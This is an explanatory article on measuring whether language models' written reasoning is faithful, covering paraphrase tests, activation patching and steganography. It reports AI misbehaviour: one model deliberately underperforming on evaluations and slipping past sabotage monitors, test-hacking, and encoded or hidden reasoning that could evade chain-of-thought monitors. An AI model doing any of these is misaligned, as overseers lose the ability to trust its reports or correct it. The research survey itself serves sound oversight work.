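# Paraphrase consistency and activation-intervention accuracy as measures of reasoning faithfulness in language models

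## What does it mean for a model's stated reasoning to be faithful?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before it answers a problem with several steps, it usually writes out some reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, computes 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13 cm, adds 5 + 12 + 13, and answers 30 cm. This reads like a record of how the model got to 30, but researchers disagree about how often a chain of thought is an accurate record.

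Developers first obtained such text by prompting, and now they train models to produce it. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results, to train its reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they respond (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Such training rewards a correct final answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* that it does not reward the model for making that answer depend on the reasoning.

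Unfaithful reasoning has become a practical problem because developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, lists universal monitoring of the model's internal work, including its chains of thought. It also reports that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI noted that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, and that it had seen no evidence of the model hiding reasoning in text that looked unrelated.

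### Faithful, plausible, correct, monitorable

A faithful explanation is usually defined as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. This definition comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who assumes that a model's explanation of a reoffending prediction is its actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing the judge could have. They also conclude that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation by looking would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

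Faithfulness is also different from correctness. If the model miscalculates the third side as 16 cm, actually uses that number, and answers 33 cm, its chain of thought is wrong but faithful. A model can also reach a correct answer with unfaithful reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes 16 for the hypotenuse, then adds 13 instead without comment and gets the right perimeter. Some computation outside the text corrected the mistake, so a reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

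Monitorability depends on the monitor as much as on the reasoning text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as monitorable for a given class of monitors when a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a baseline on held-out cases. In one study, a jury of three language models received some code, another model's security analysis of it, that model's final answer and the reference answer. The jury graded one model's analyses with an accuracy of 0.42, whereas always choosing the most common grade would have scored 0.53. Such a failure can come entirely from the monitor, so it is weak evidence about whether the analyses were faithful. In a second study, a monitor correctly identified the cases where a hint had changed the answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did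 equally well, so the test could not establish that the reasoning text had helped the monitor.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's computation and loses information, so for almost any explanation method, someone can find an input where the explanation doesn't match the computation. They would rather know on which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

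### Two routes from prompt to answer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer passes every token through a stack of layers, and at each layer and token position it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Each layer adds its output to a running sum at that position, called the residual stream. Later positions can use activations from earlier positions, including those in the prompt.

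This leaves two ways for the prompt to affect the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. On the route P → C → A, the prompt shapes the reasoning and the reasoning shapes the answer. On the route P → A, the answer draws on the prompt directly and the reasoning is bypassed text. Jia and colleagues require three properties of a faithful chain of thought:

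- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer. Formally, H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once one has the reasoning, is low.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning has absorbed whatever in the prompt bears on the answer. Formally, I(P; A | C), the further information the prompt gives about the answer to someone who already has the reasoning, is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so that disturbing the reasoning changes the answer. Nobody can read this off a transcript; it takes an experiment.

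Sufficiency and necessity are independent. For example, a chain of thought is sufficient but unnecessary if it contains everything needed to derive the answer even though the model answers directly from the prompt.

In a variation on the triangle example, also from Barez and colleagues, the prompt includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If the model still writes a sum of 30 but answers 32, completeness fails, because only the prompt explains the answer. But if the model copies the false sum into its last step and answers 32 from there, the reasoning determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and editing the 32 in the text would probably change the result. All three conditions then hold, or nearly hold, even though the reader can't tell that the number came from a planted line. So it seems best to treat the three properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

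Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Their entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models in that order, but one of their necessity measures, which compares the answer probabilities with and without access to the reasoning, ranked them in the wrong order.

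### How stated reasoning goes wrong

Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes after its answer is already determined internally. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for it by cutting the chain of thought short and asking for the answer early. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. How much the same model depends on its reasoning can thus vary widely between tasks. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning might still describe the model's computation accurately, but that there is no strong reason to expect it to.

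In encoded reasoning, the model relies on information in the text's wording, not in its meaning to a human reader. Liu and colleagues mention models encoding digits in punctuation or spacing and mapping arithmetic operations onto innocent-looking function words. They also describe internalised reasoning, where the useful computation happens in the activations while the model writes tokens that do not express it.

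A chain of thought can also omit a factor that influenced the answer. In a classic experiment, recounted by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had chosen, even when it was wrong.

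Many later experiments follow this design, with a hint in place of the pattern, and count how often the model's reasoning mentions using it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this count confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since any short text about a large computation must leave things out. They reproduced the usual result that at least 80% of the chains of thought behind hint-driven answers did not mention the hint. Yet when they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so some of that reasoning did affect the answer. They also found that an unmentioned hint can act partly by influencing the written reasoning, as in the copied-sum case. An omission therefore does not prove that the model reached its answer without using its written reasoning.

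Their other argument is weaker. One model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once in 16 samples, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But extra samples made little difference for hints given as metadata or visual marks. In practice, a monitor also has only one chain of thought to read, so a mention in another sample wouldn't help it.

### Sceptics and monitors

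Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought on its own is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They would accept an idealised causal account that leaves out some internal operations, but they doubt that current models supply even that, partly because transformers process many things in parallel while a written argument proceeds step by step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, it combines something like a lookup table with ordinary addition features, but its written explanation describes carrying digits. Networks also have redundant pathways and show self-repair, in which other parts compensate when one is disturbed, so the step a model writes down may be one of several that would have produced the answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and 21.7% based a method or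 a safety argument on the assumption that the text accurately describes the computation.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that chains of thought are incomplete but still useful for catching misbehavior. For example, models that exploit flaws in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A transformer can also pass results from its late layers back to its early layers only by writing a token and reading it again, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. This argument doesn't cover short computations, but Korbak and colleagues expect the most severe harms to need long chains of planning, though they call this an open question.

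The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using chains of thought for monitoring, and Korbak and colleagues warn against treating benign-looking text as strong evidence of safety. They differ mostly on how much to rely on unverified text. The structural argument also holds only while models use the architecture it assumes. According to Fortune (2026), Astra's use of looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further, until models reason in steps that no human can read.

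### Two measures

Paraphrase consistency is the share of items on which a model gives the same answer after its stated reasoning is reworded without changing the meaning. In the triangle problem, "takes the square root to get 13 cm" might become "so the longest side measures 13 cm". If a model keeps its answer on 180 of 200 problems, its paraphrase consistency is 90%. A low figure suggests that the answer depends on the wording itself, as it would in encoded reasoning. A complementary test changes the meaning, such as by replacing 13 with 16. A model that relies on its reasoning should often change its answer after such an edit.

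Intervention accuracy tests the model's internal computation through activation patching, in which a researcher replaces activations in one run of the model with activations saved from another. Suppose the model also solves a triangle with legs of 8 and 15, whose hypotenuse is 17 and whose perimeter is 40. According to the written steps, the model computes the hypotenuse and then adds it to the legs. If an activation carries the hypotenuse, copying it from this second run into the first should change the model's answer from 30 to 5 + 12 + 17 = 34. Intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, called the counterfactual answer. General disruption is unlikely to produce 34, since it is the answer to neither original problem. A degradation measure is less demanding because it scores only how far an intervention lowers the probability of the original answer, 30,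 without predicting what should replace it.

Neither "paraphrase consistency" nor "activation-intervention accuracy" has one standard definition. The established metric closest to the second is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of activation swaps after which the model gives the output that a hypothesised causal model predicts. Researchers also measure faithfulness in other ways. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) scores it by how much the chain of thought helps a predictor guess the model's answers to similar questions, which involves neither paraphrasing nor activations.

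Paraphrase experiments look so alike that the differences between their measures are easy to miss. Lanham and colleagues compared accuracy before and after rewording, which can stay the same even when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Liu and colleagues use a score called Paraphrasability, which divides the change in the answer's log-probability by the combined size of the two log-probabilities. Zero means that rewording had no effect, and −1 is the worst possible value. If rewording lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.5, Paraphrasability falls to about −0.74, but the answer may well remain the model's first choice, in which case a count of unchanged answers would stay the same.

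## How does the paraphrase test work, and what has it found?

Lanham and colleagues designed their paraphrase test in 2023 to look for encoded reasoning, in which a model hides information in the wording of its reasoning. They suspected that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to shape a model's behaviour, might encourage this. Raters who prefer short, correct answers could lead a model to pack extra information into its phrasing, and raters who penalise certain content could lead it to disguise that content. In either case, rewording the text should destroy some of the hidden information and make the answers worse.

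### The original experiment

Suppose a model has written four sentences of reasoning about the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The test then has four steps:

1. Cut the reasoning after one of its sentences, for example the second, where the model has worked out that 5² + 12² = 169.
2. Give this prefix to a rewriter, a language model with instructions to convey exactly the same information in different words. The rewriter does not see the question.
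3. Put the reworded prefix back into the original prompt and let the original model write the rest of its reasoning.
4. Ask the model for its single most likely answer.

Lanham and colleagues reworded the first sentence alone, then the first two, and so on. They hid the question from the rewriting model because a model given the question might try to solve the problem and return better reasoning than it received. They also decided against simply rewording the whole chain of thought, because its last steps almost always state the answer. A competent rewriter would preserve "the perimeter is 30 cm", and the model would then answer 30 even if the earlier wording had contained hidden information.

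Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned as a dialogue assistant, on eight multiple-choice tasks, including school science, algebra word problems and logic. They collected 100 chains of thought for each problem. Accuracy after rewording the reasoning closely matched the original accuracy on almost all tasks, regardless of how much of the text changed. The researchers concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to encode information responsible for the accuracy gains from reasoning.

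However, writing out the reasoning substantially improved accuracy only on the algebra problems, from 28% to 43%. It added less than 5 percentage points on six other tasks and lowered accuracy on the eighth. On the easiest science questions, the gain was 0.77 points, so even if hidden information had produced all of it, the effect of destroying that information would have been hard to see in the results. Most of the evidence against encoded reasoning therefore comes from the algebra problems.

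The experiment also predates today's reasoning models. Its chains of thought came from prompting and averaged four sentences. Reasoning models write much longer ones, and their training has given them more opportunity to develop an encoding, so they need to be tested separately.

### Consistency and accuracy

Paraphrase consistency compares answers item by item, not overall accuracies. If aᵢ is the model's answer to item i with the original text and aᵢ′ is its answer with the reworded text, then over N items

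paraphrase consistency = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[aᵢ′ = aᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that repeats the same mistake counts as consistent.

To see how this differs from equal accuracy, take 100 items on which a model gets 70 right both before and after rewording:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
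|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 60 | 10 |
| **Wrong before** | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy is unchanged, but at least 20 answers have changed, so consistency is at most 80%. It could be as low as 60%, because the model may have given two different wrong answers to each of the 20 items in the bottom right corner. In general, consistency can be anywhere from 40% to 100% when accuracy stays at 70%. A change in accuracy is more informative. If accuracy falls by 15 points, at least 15% of the answers changed, so consistency is at most 85%.

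In an appendix, Lanham and colleagues also report how often the model gave the same answer after rewording. They reasoned that if the text contained an encoded message, rewording more of it would corrupt more of the message, so agreement with the original answer should stay flat or fall as the reworded prefix gets longer. For most tasks, agreement rose smoothly instead, which makes sense if a longer prefix commits the model more firmly to a conclusion whatever the wording. The algebra and logic tasks were slight exceptions, with flatter curves over the early steps of six-sentence chains. Cutting the reasoning short also changed the answer most on these two tasks, so a hint of encoding there would matter more than elsewhere. But Lanham and colleagues point out that accuracy held up, so any encoding wasn't an important source of accuracy.

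Consistency also needs a baseline, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, two ordinary runs will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A paraphrase consistency of 68% would then be no evidence that rewording had an effect. Lanham and colleagues plotted their agreement rates against the chance that two independent chains of thought reach the same answer. A stricter control would be to generate several continuations from the same unreworded prefix, since sharing a prefix already makes the answers more alike.

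### Rewording the question, the reasoning or the training data

Researchers use the word "paraphrase" for experiments that change different texts. In one kind, they reword the question and let the model reason from scratch. This tests whether the model's answers are sensitive to the question's wording, but it provides little evidence about faithfulness. A model might misread the new question, write reasoning that accurately reflects the misreading, and reach a different answer. Its consistency would be low even though its reasoning was faithful both times.

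Lanham and colleagues reworded the reasoning while keeping the question fixed. If the answers change more often than the baseline predicts, the wording of the earlier steps influences what the model does next. The wording could contain encoded information, but the model could also be responding to ordinary style, such as how confident the text sounds.

A developer can also reword the reasoning traces used in distillation, where one model learns to imitate text that another has produced. If a model trained on reworded traces performs as well as one trained on the originals, the original wording probably contained little that a model needs to perform well. This test compares the two models' average scores, so it does not measure paraphrase consistency for individual items. Its advantage is that the model gets used to the reworded style during training, whereas a model given a reworded prefix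 in the middle of a problem may do worse simply because the text is unfamiliar.

### Reworded reasoning in newer models

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the most detailed test on reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They used nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters. They kept only problems that all nine had solved: 600 in maths, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, changed the text, and let the model continue eight times.

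Two of the seven kinds of change were benign. One reworded the reasoning, and in the other a different model added a single reasoning step. The other five inserted random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia passage, a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about another topic. For the rewording, a separate model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, rewrote everything up to the interruption, with instructions to preserve every piece of information and leave out any final answer. Unlike Lanham and colleagues' rewriter, this one could see the problem, so it might have repaired some of the reasoning, which would make the tested models look more stable than they are.

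Because every original answer was correct, any wrong answer afterwards is a changed answer. The share of wrong continuations is therefore a flip rate, and paraphrase consistency is 100% minus that figure. The flip rates on the maths problems were as follows:

| Model | First 10% reworded | First 90% reworded | Another model's step added at 10% | Wrong step added at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
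| QwQ-32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 8.7% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.8% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.7% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 19.6% | 5.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.9% | 5.5% | 14.9% | 18.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 8.3% |

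Not all of these flips are due to the rewording. von Recum and colleagues attribute all errors to their interventions because every model had already solved every problem, but a model that samples its words at random can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. The column for a harmless added step shows roughly how often answers change anyway. For Phi-4, that rate is almost as high as the rate after rewording, so there is little sign that rewording affects its answers. But for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Nemotron, rewording the first tenth of the reasoning changed nearly a fifth of the answers, while a harmless step changed about one in a hundred.

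Those two models were also far more likely to go wrong after a rewording that was meant to keep the meaning than after a deliberately wrong step. The comparison isn't quite even, because rewording changes the whole prefix, while the wrong step is only added at the end. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if meaning mattered and wording didn't. Size doesn't explain which models are stable, since the three models with 32 billion parameters have flip rates of 0.5%, 0.9% and 16.8%. All five R1-Distill models, which learned from the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, have flip rates above 13%. Perhaps learning to reason by imitation ties a model more closely to one style, though the study doesn't test this.

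To check whether the rewriter had changed the traces' meaning, von Recum and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare 100 original traces with their reworded versions in each subject. It judged 93% of the pairs equivalent in maths, 92% in logic and 98% in science. Even if every maths trace whose meaning changed had led to a wrong answer, those traces would account for fewer than half of the early flips in the most sensitive models.

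Von Recum and colleagues suggest that this happens because rewording removes expressions of doubt, such as "wait, let me check". About 15% of sentences in the untouched reasoning expressed doubt, compared with about 7% in the reworded prefixes. The share stayed near 8% in the text the models wrote afterwards, apparently because they had picked up the more assertive style. Seven of the nine models also produced reasoning that was 22% to 62% shorter than the original. The researchers infer that models that express less doubt stop too early and miss their mistakes.

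This explanation probably covers only part of the effect. QwQ-32B's reasoning became 44% shorter, yet its flip rate was below 1%. Nemotron's became more than three times as long, and it still lost many correct answers. Phi-4's also grew several times longer, but it did so after every kind of intervention, including the harmless added step. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also appended the word "Wait" after each intervention and measured the share of problems on which a model got at least five of its eight continuations right. This prompt for doubt helped much less after an early rewording, where the share rose by an average of 3 percentage points, than after the start of an unrelated chain of thought, where it rose by more than 20.

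Dropping a "wait" may also change more than the wording. If the word prompts the model to go back and check a step, it is arguably part of the reasoning, and a paraphrase without it hasn't fully preserved the meaning. If it is only a mannerism, then the models are sensitive to style. In either case, the doubt is expressed in readable text rather than encoded, so high flip rates in this experiment are weak evidence of hidden information.

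von Recum and colleagues also looked at activations. They trained simple linear classifiers on the residual stream to tell reworded reasoning from a model's own, and these were up to 99.6% accurate in later layers. They take this as a sign that models represent their native style differently. However, the two kinds of text differ visibly on the page, so it would be surprising if the activations didn't differ too. The classifiers cannot show whether that difference has any effect on the answer.

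### A laboratory's test with reworded training data

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Anthropic, 2025) tests the effect of paraphrasing training data. It starts with 10,000 correct chains of thought that an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for maths problems. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them. Anthropic then fine-tuned two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not been trained to reason, one on the paraphrases and the other on the originals. The two copies scored very similarly on MATH, a standard set of maths problems. Anthropic concluded that encoded reasoning plays no significant role in Claude's performance on these problems.

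Such a result would mean little if the chains of thought contributed nothing to begin with, so Anthropic also trained some models to leave the reasoning empty and others to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both groups performed poorly, so a model needs reasoning with some content to do well on these problems, and extra tokens to compute over are not enough.

The rewriting method affected the results. In the main experiment, the instructions imposed a standard format, and Anthropic discarded the roughly 10% of traces whose length had changed by a quarter or more. When it reworded the text in separate chunks, without this filter and with slightly different instructions, the style became less uniform and the resulting models did worse, especially the smaller ones. A drop in performance can therefore occur simply because the new text is harder to imitate. Anthropic also tried deleting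 words at random, using a weaker base model. Removing 5% of the words hurt performance slightly and removing 20% hurt it much more, with no significant difference between original and reworded traces. Anthropic considers this result ambiguous, because a model might struggle with badly damaged text whether or not it had contained a code.

The rewriter also treated doubt differently from the one in von Recum and colleagues' study. In Anthropic's published samples, it replaces remarks like "Actually, hang on" with the blunt "This is wrong", followed by a suggestion to try something else. It keeps the decision to go back and check, but in a standardised form. Rewording may have done so little harm partly for this reason, and partly because the new model had a chance to learn the style.

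A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* described a more direct test. The original model would pause after every chunk of reasoning, another model would reword that chunk, and the original would continue from the reworded version, so it would never see its own phrasing. If its accuracy stayed about the same, one could conclude that it relies on the meaning of its text. Anthropic had tried something like this in an exploratory experiment, but the procedure seemed to distract the model. Asking it to divide its thoughts into blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, so a drop in accuracy under the full procedure would be hard to interpret.

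Anthropic's null result is also ambiguous, because either there was no encoding or the rewording failed to remove it. Anthropic tried to make the second possibility less likely by having the rewriter vary its phrasing at random and follow standardisation rules, but a model could in principle use a code that survives both. Encoded reasoning may also have helped Claude learn during its original training, even if a model that imitates the finished traces can do without it. The experiment covers only one early version of one model on maths problems, which give a model little reason to conceal anything. Reasoning about how to evade a monitor might be quite different.

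Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) write in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that Anthropic's test cannot detect codes that survive paraphrasing. (Steganography means hiding a message in text that looks innocent.) They propose a measure that doesn't depend on rewording. It compares how much the same reasoning text improves the task performance of two agents of similar ability, the first of which might know the code while the second does not. The difference between the two improvements is the steganographic gap. For example, if the text raises the first agent's accuracy from 50% to 80% and the second's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points, and two thirds of the text's usable information is available only to the first. It is hard to find a second agent that is equally capable, and a weaker one would gain less even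 from reasoning that hides nothing.

Independent evidence suggests that current models have difficulty reasoning in hidden form. *NEST* (2026) evaluates 34 models prompted to reason secretly inside harmless-looking text. Even the most advanced models did better with meaningless filler tokens than with hidden reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) compares three ways of eliciting hidden reasoning and finds that models learn to hide a known message, or to reason in an obviously strange code, more easily than to reason in text that looks innocent. These results make it more likely that Anthropic found no sign of encoding because there was little or none.

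## What does a stable or changed answer under paraphrase leave undecided?

A model that ignores its written reasoning scores 100% on paraphrase consistency, the same as a model that works from the meaning of every step. Suppose a model settles on 30 cm as soon as it has processed the triangle problem and only then writes its reasoning. It will answer 30 cm however anyone rewords the steps, and it would give the same answer if the steps were replaced with unrelated text.

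### How much the reasoning mattered in the original experiment

Two other tests that Lanham and colleagues ran on the same eight tasks show how much their model depended on its reasoning. In one, they cut the chain of thought short after each sentence in turn. In the other, a language model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the reasoning from there and then answered. For both tests, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the cut or mistake, and measured the area over the curve. An area of 0 means the answer never changed. An area of 0.44 means it changed in about 44% of cases, averaged over positions.

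| Task | Area, reasoning cut short | Area, mistake added | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
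| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On ARC Easy, even a mistake in the reasoning changed the answer only about 7% of the time. We would expect rewording to change it no more often, so stable answers on this task are very weak evidence about encoding. On AQuA, the answer often changed when the reasoning changed, so a stable answer there is more informative.

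On the logic questions, accuracy again misses many changed answers. Writing out the reasoning raised the model's accuracy by only 1 point, but cutting that reasoning short changed about a quarter of the answers.

Lanham and colleagues found at least 80% of the added mistakes plausible, so up to a fifth may not have been proper mistakes, which would make the model look less dependent on its reasoning than it was. Random sampling makes it look more dependent, because the model wrote a fresh continuation after each mistake, and a fresh continuation sometimes reaches a different answer anyway. This may be partly why adding mistakes changed more answers than cutting the reasoning short did on every task.

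In one example, 30% of a fictional population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. After an edit changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. It did not return to its original answer of 7.2%, even though that was slightly closer to 6%.

Larger models also depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less often, and at a fixed size, models changed their answers less often on easier sums. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down depends little on the text it writes. Paraphrase consistency could therefore rise from one generation of models to the next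 simply because the newer models depend less on their written reasoning.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning steps scored only 14.1% for necessity on 100 sentiment-classification items. Telling the model to explain why each step was necessary increased the average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6 but raised necessity only to 15.4%. A prompt that asked for the key indicators of sentiment one by one raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

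### Four combinations

A paraphrase result is easier to interpret next to the result of a meaning-changing edit:

| | Meaning-changing edits often change the answer | Meaning-changing edits rarely change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable under paraphrase** | The answer depends on what the reasoning says | The answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, or the model corrects the edit |
| **Unstable under paraphrase** | The answer depends on the text, including its wording: encoded reasoning, sensitivity to style, or a poor paraphrase | The wording matters more than the visible meaning: sensitivity to style, chance, or a code behind irrelevant text |

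Faithful reasoning should give answers that stay the same when the question is paraphrased and change when its meaning changes. Some misleading reasoning can also do this, such as a chain of thought with a false sum that the model copied from the prompt.

Stable but unresponsive answers suggest post-hoc or internalised reasoning. Liu and colleagues expect a Paraphrasability score of zero from both healthy and internalised reasoning, so paraphrasing alone cannot separate them. To tell them apart, they propose replacing the reasoning with equally long reasoning about an unrelated task. This should lower the probability of the answer if the model needs the content of the reasoning, but not if it only needs tokens to compute over. To detect post-hoc reasoning, they remove the reasoning and check whether the answer stays the same.

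In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, early rewording changed far more of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's answers than a wrong step did, so its answers came close to being both unstable under paraphrase and unresponsive to errors. This pattern could come from a code hidden behind irrelevant text, or from a model that detects wrong steps but handles an unfamiliar style badly.

An overall consistency figure can hide differences between items. Suppose a model keeps its answer on 190 of 200 problems after rewording, a consistency of 95%. A meaning-changing edit changes the answer on only 40 problems, and these include all 10 whose answers changed after rewording. On those 40 problems, where the reasoning matters, consistency is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Even this figure needs careful interpretation, because the 40 will include some problems on which the model's answer varies from run to run even when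 the text is unchanged.

### Does the answer follow the reasoning?

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) draws a related distinction for small synthetic problems. A chain whose steps agree with one another may come from step-by-step reasoning or from an explanation after the fact. Telling these apart requires changing an intermediate step so that it contradicts the problem, then checking which of the two the solution follows. In the triangle problem, that means leaving the legs at 5 and 12 and writing 16 for the hypotenuse. The model will then give a perimeter of 33 if it follows the written step and 30 if it follows the problem.

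Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, applied this idea to 12 open reasoning models with 7,186 items in seven tasks, from code and maths to legal decisions. Each model first answers an item normally. It then starts again from a flawed argument for a particular wrong answer, which OpenAI's o3 has written and the researchers have placed at the start of the model's own reasoning. The researchers keep only cases where the flawed argument supports a different answer from the model's original reasoning. A model counts as faithful on an item if it meets two conditions:

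- **Stance consistency:** in both runs, the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer support the same conclusion, or the model openly identifies what was wrong and why it is changing course.
- **Causal influence:** the flawed argument changes the conclusion of the model's subsequent reasoning, its final answer, or both.

RFEval measures stance consistency between the parts of a single output. It includes no rewording, so it does not measure paraphrase consistency.

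Han and colleagues classed 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful outputs, at 73.3%, compared with 27.5% for gpt-oss-120b and 26.1% for Magistral-Small. Most failures were inconsistencies in the run with the flawed argument. For example, a model might start from an argument for option B and finish with option A without explaining what was wrong with B. Such silent corrections improve accuracy, but the stated reasoning doesn't lead to the answer. Han and colleagues think they are especially likely in code and maths, where a model has to fix any error to reach a result. Only 24.2% of code outputs and 28.1% of maths outputs were faithful, compared with 70.2% for legal decisions.

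Reinforcement learning seemed to reduce faithfulness. In two model families, Han and colleagues compared versions trained only on worked examples with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The faithful share was lower with reinforcement learning, at 46.3% against 60.1% for MiMo-7B and 50.9% against 61.4% for Olmo-3-7B. The researchers suggest that this training mostly rewards correct final answers and proper formatting, and gives models no incentive to make their reasoning match the answer.

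The published formula counts a model as unfaithful if it openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original answer, because the model is consistent but shows no causal influence. This seems harsh, since the written reasoning may explain exactly why the answer stayed the same. The 49.7% therefore should not be read as the share of cases where models ignored their reasoning. The problem affects a minority of the failures, since failures of causal influence were less common than inconsistencies.

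Von Recum and colleagues' results show how common such recoveries can be. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B stayed more than 99% accurate even after five successive wrong steps, with time to reason between them. A wrong step still made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's reasoning 10% longer on average, compared with 1% for a harmless added step. An unchanged answer can therefore come from a model that processed the edit and rejected it, and distinguishing this from a model that ignored the edit requires reading the continuation.

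### Edits with a known right answer

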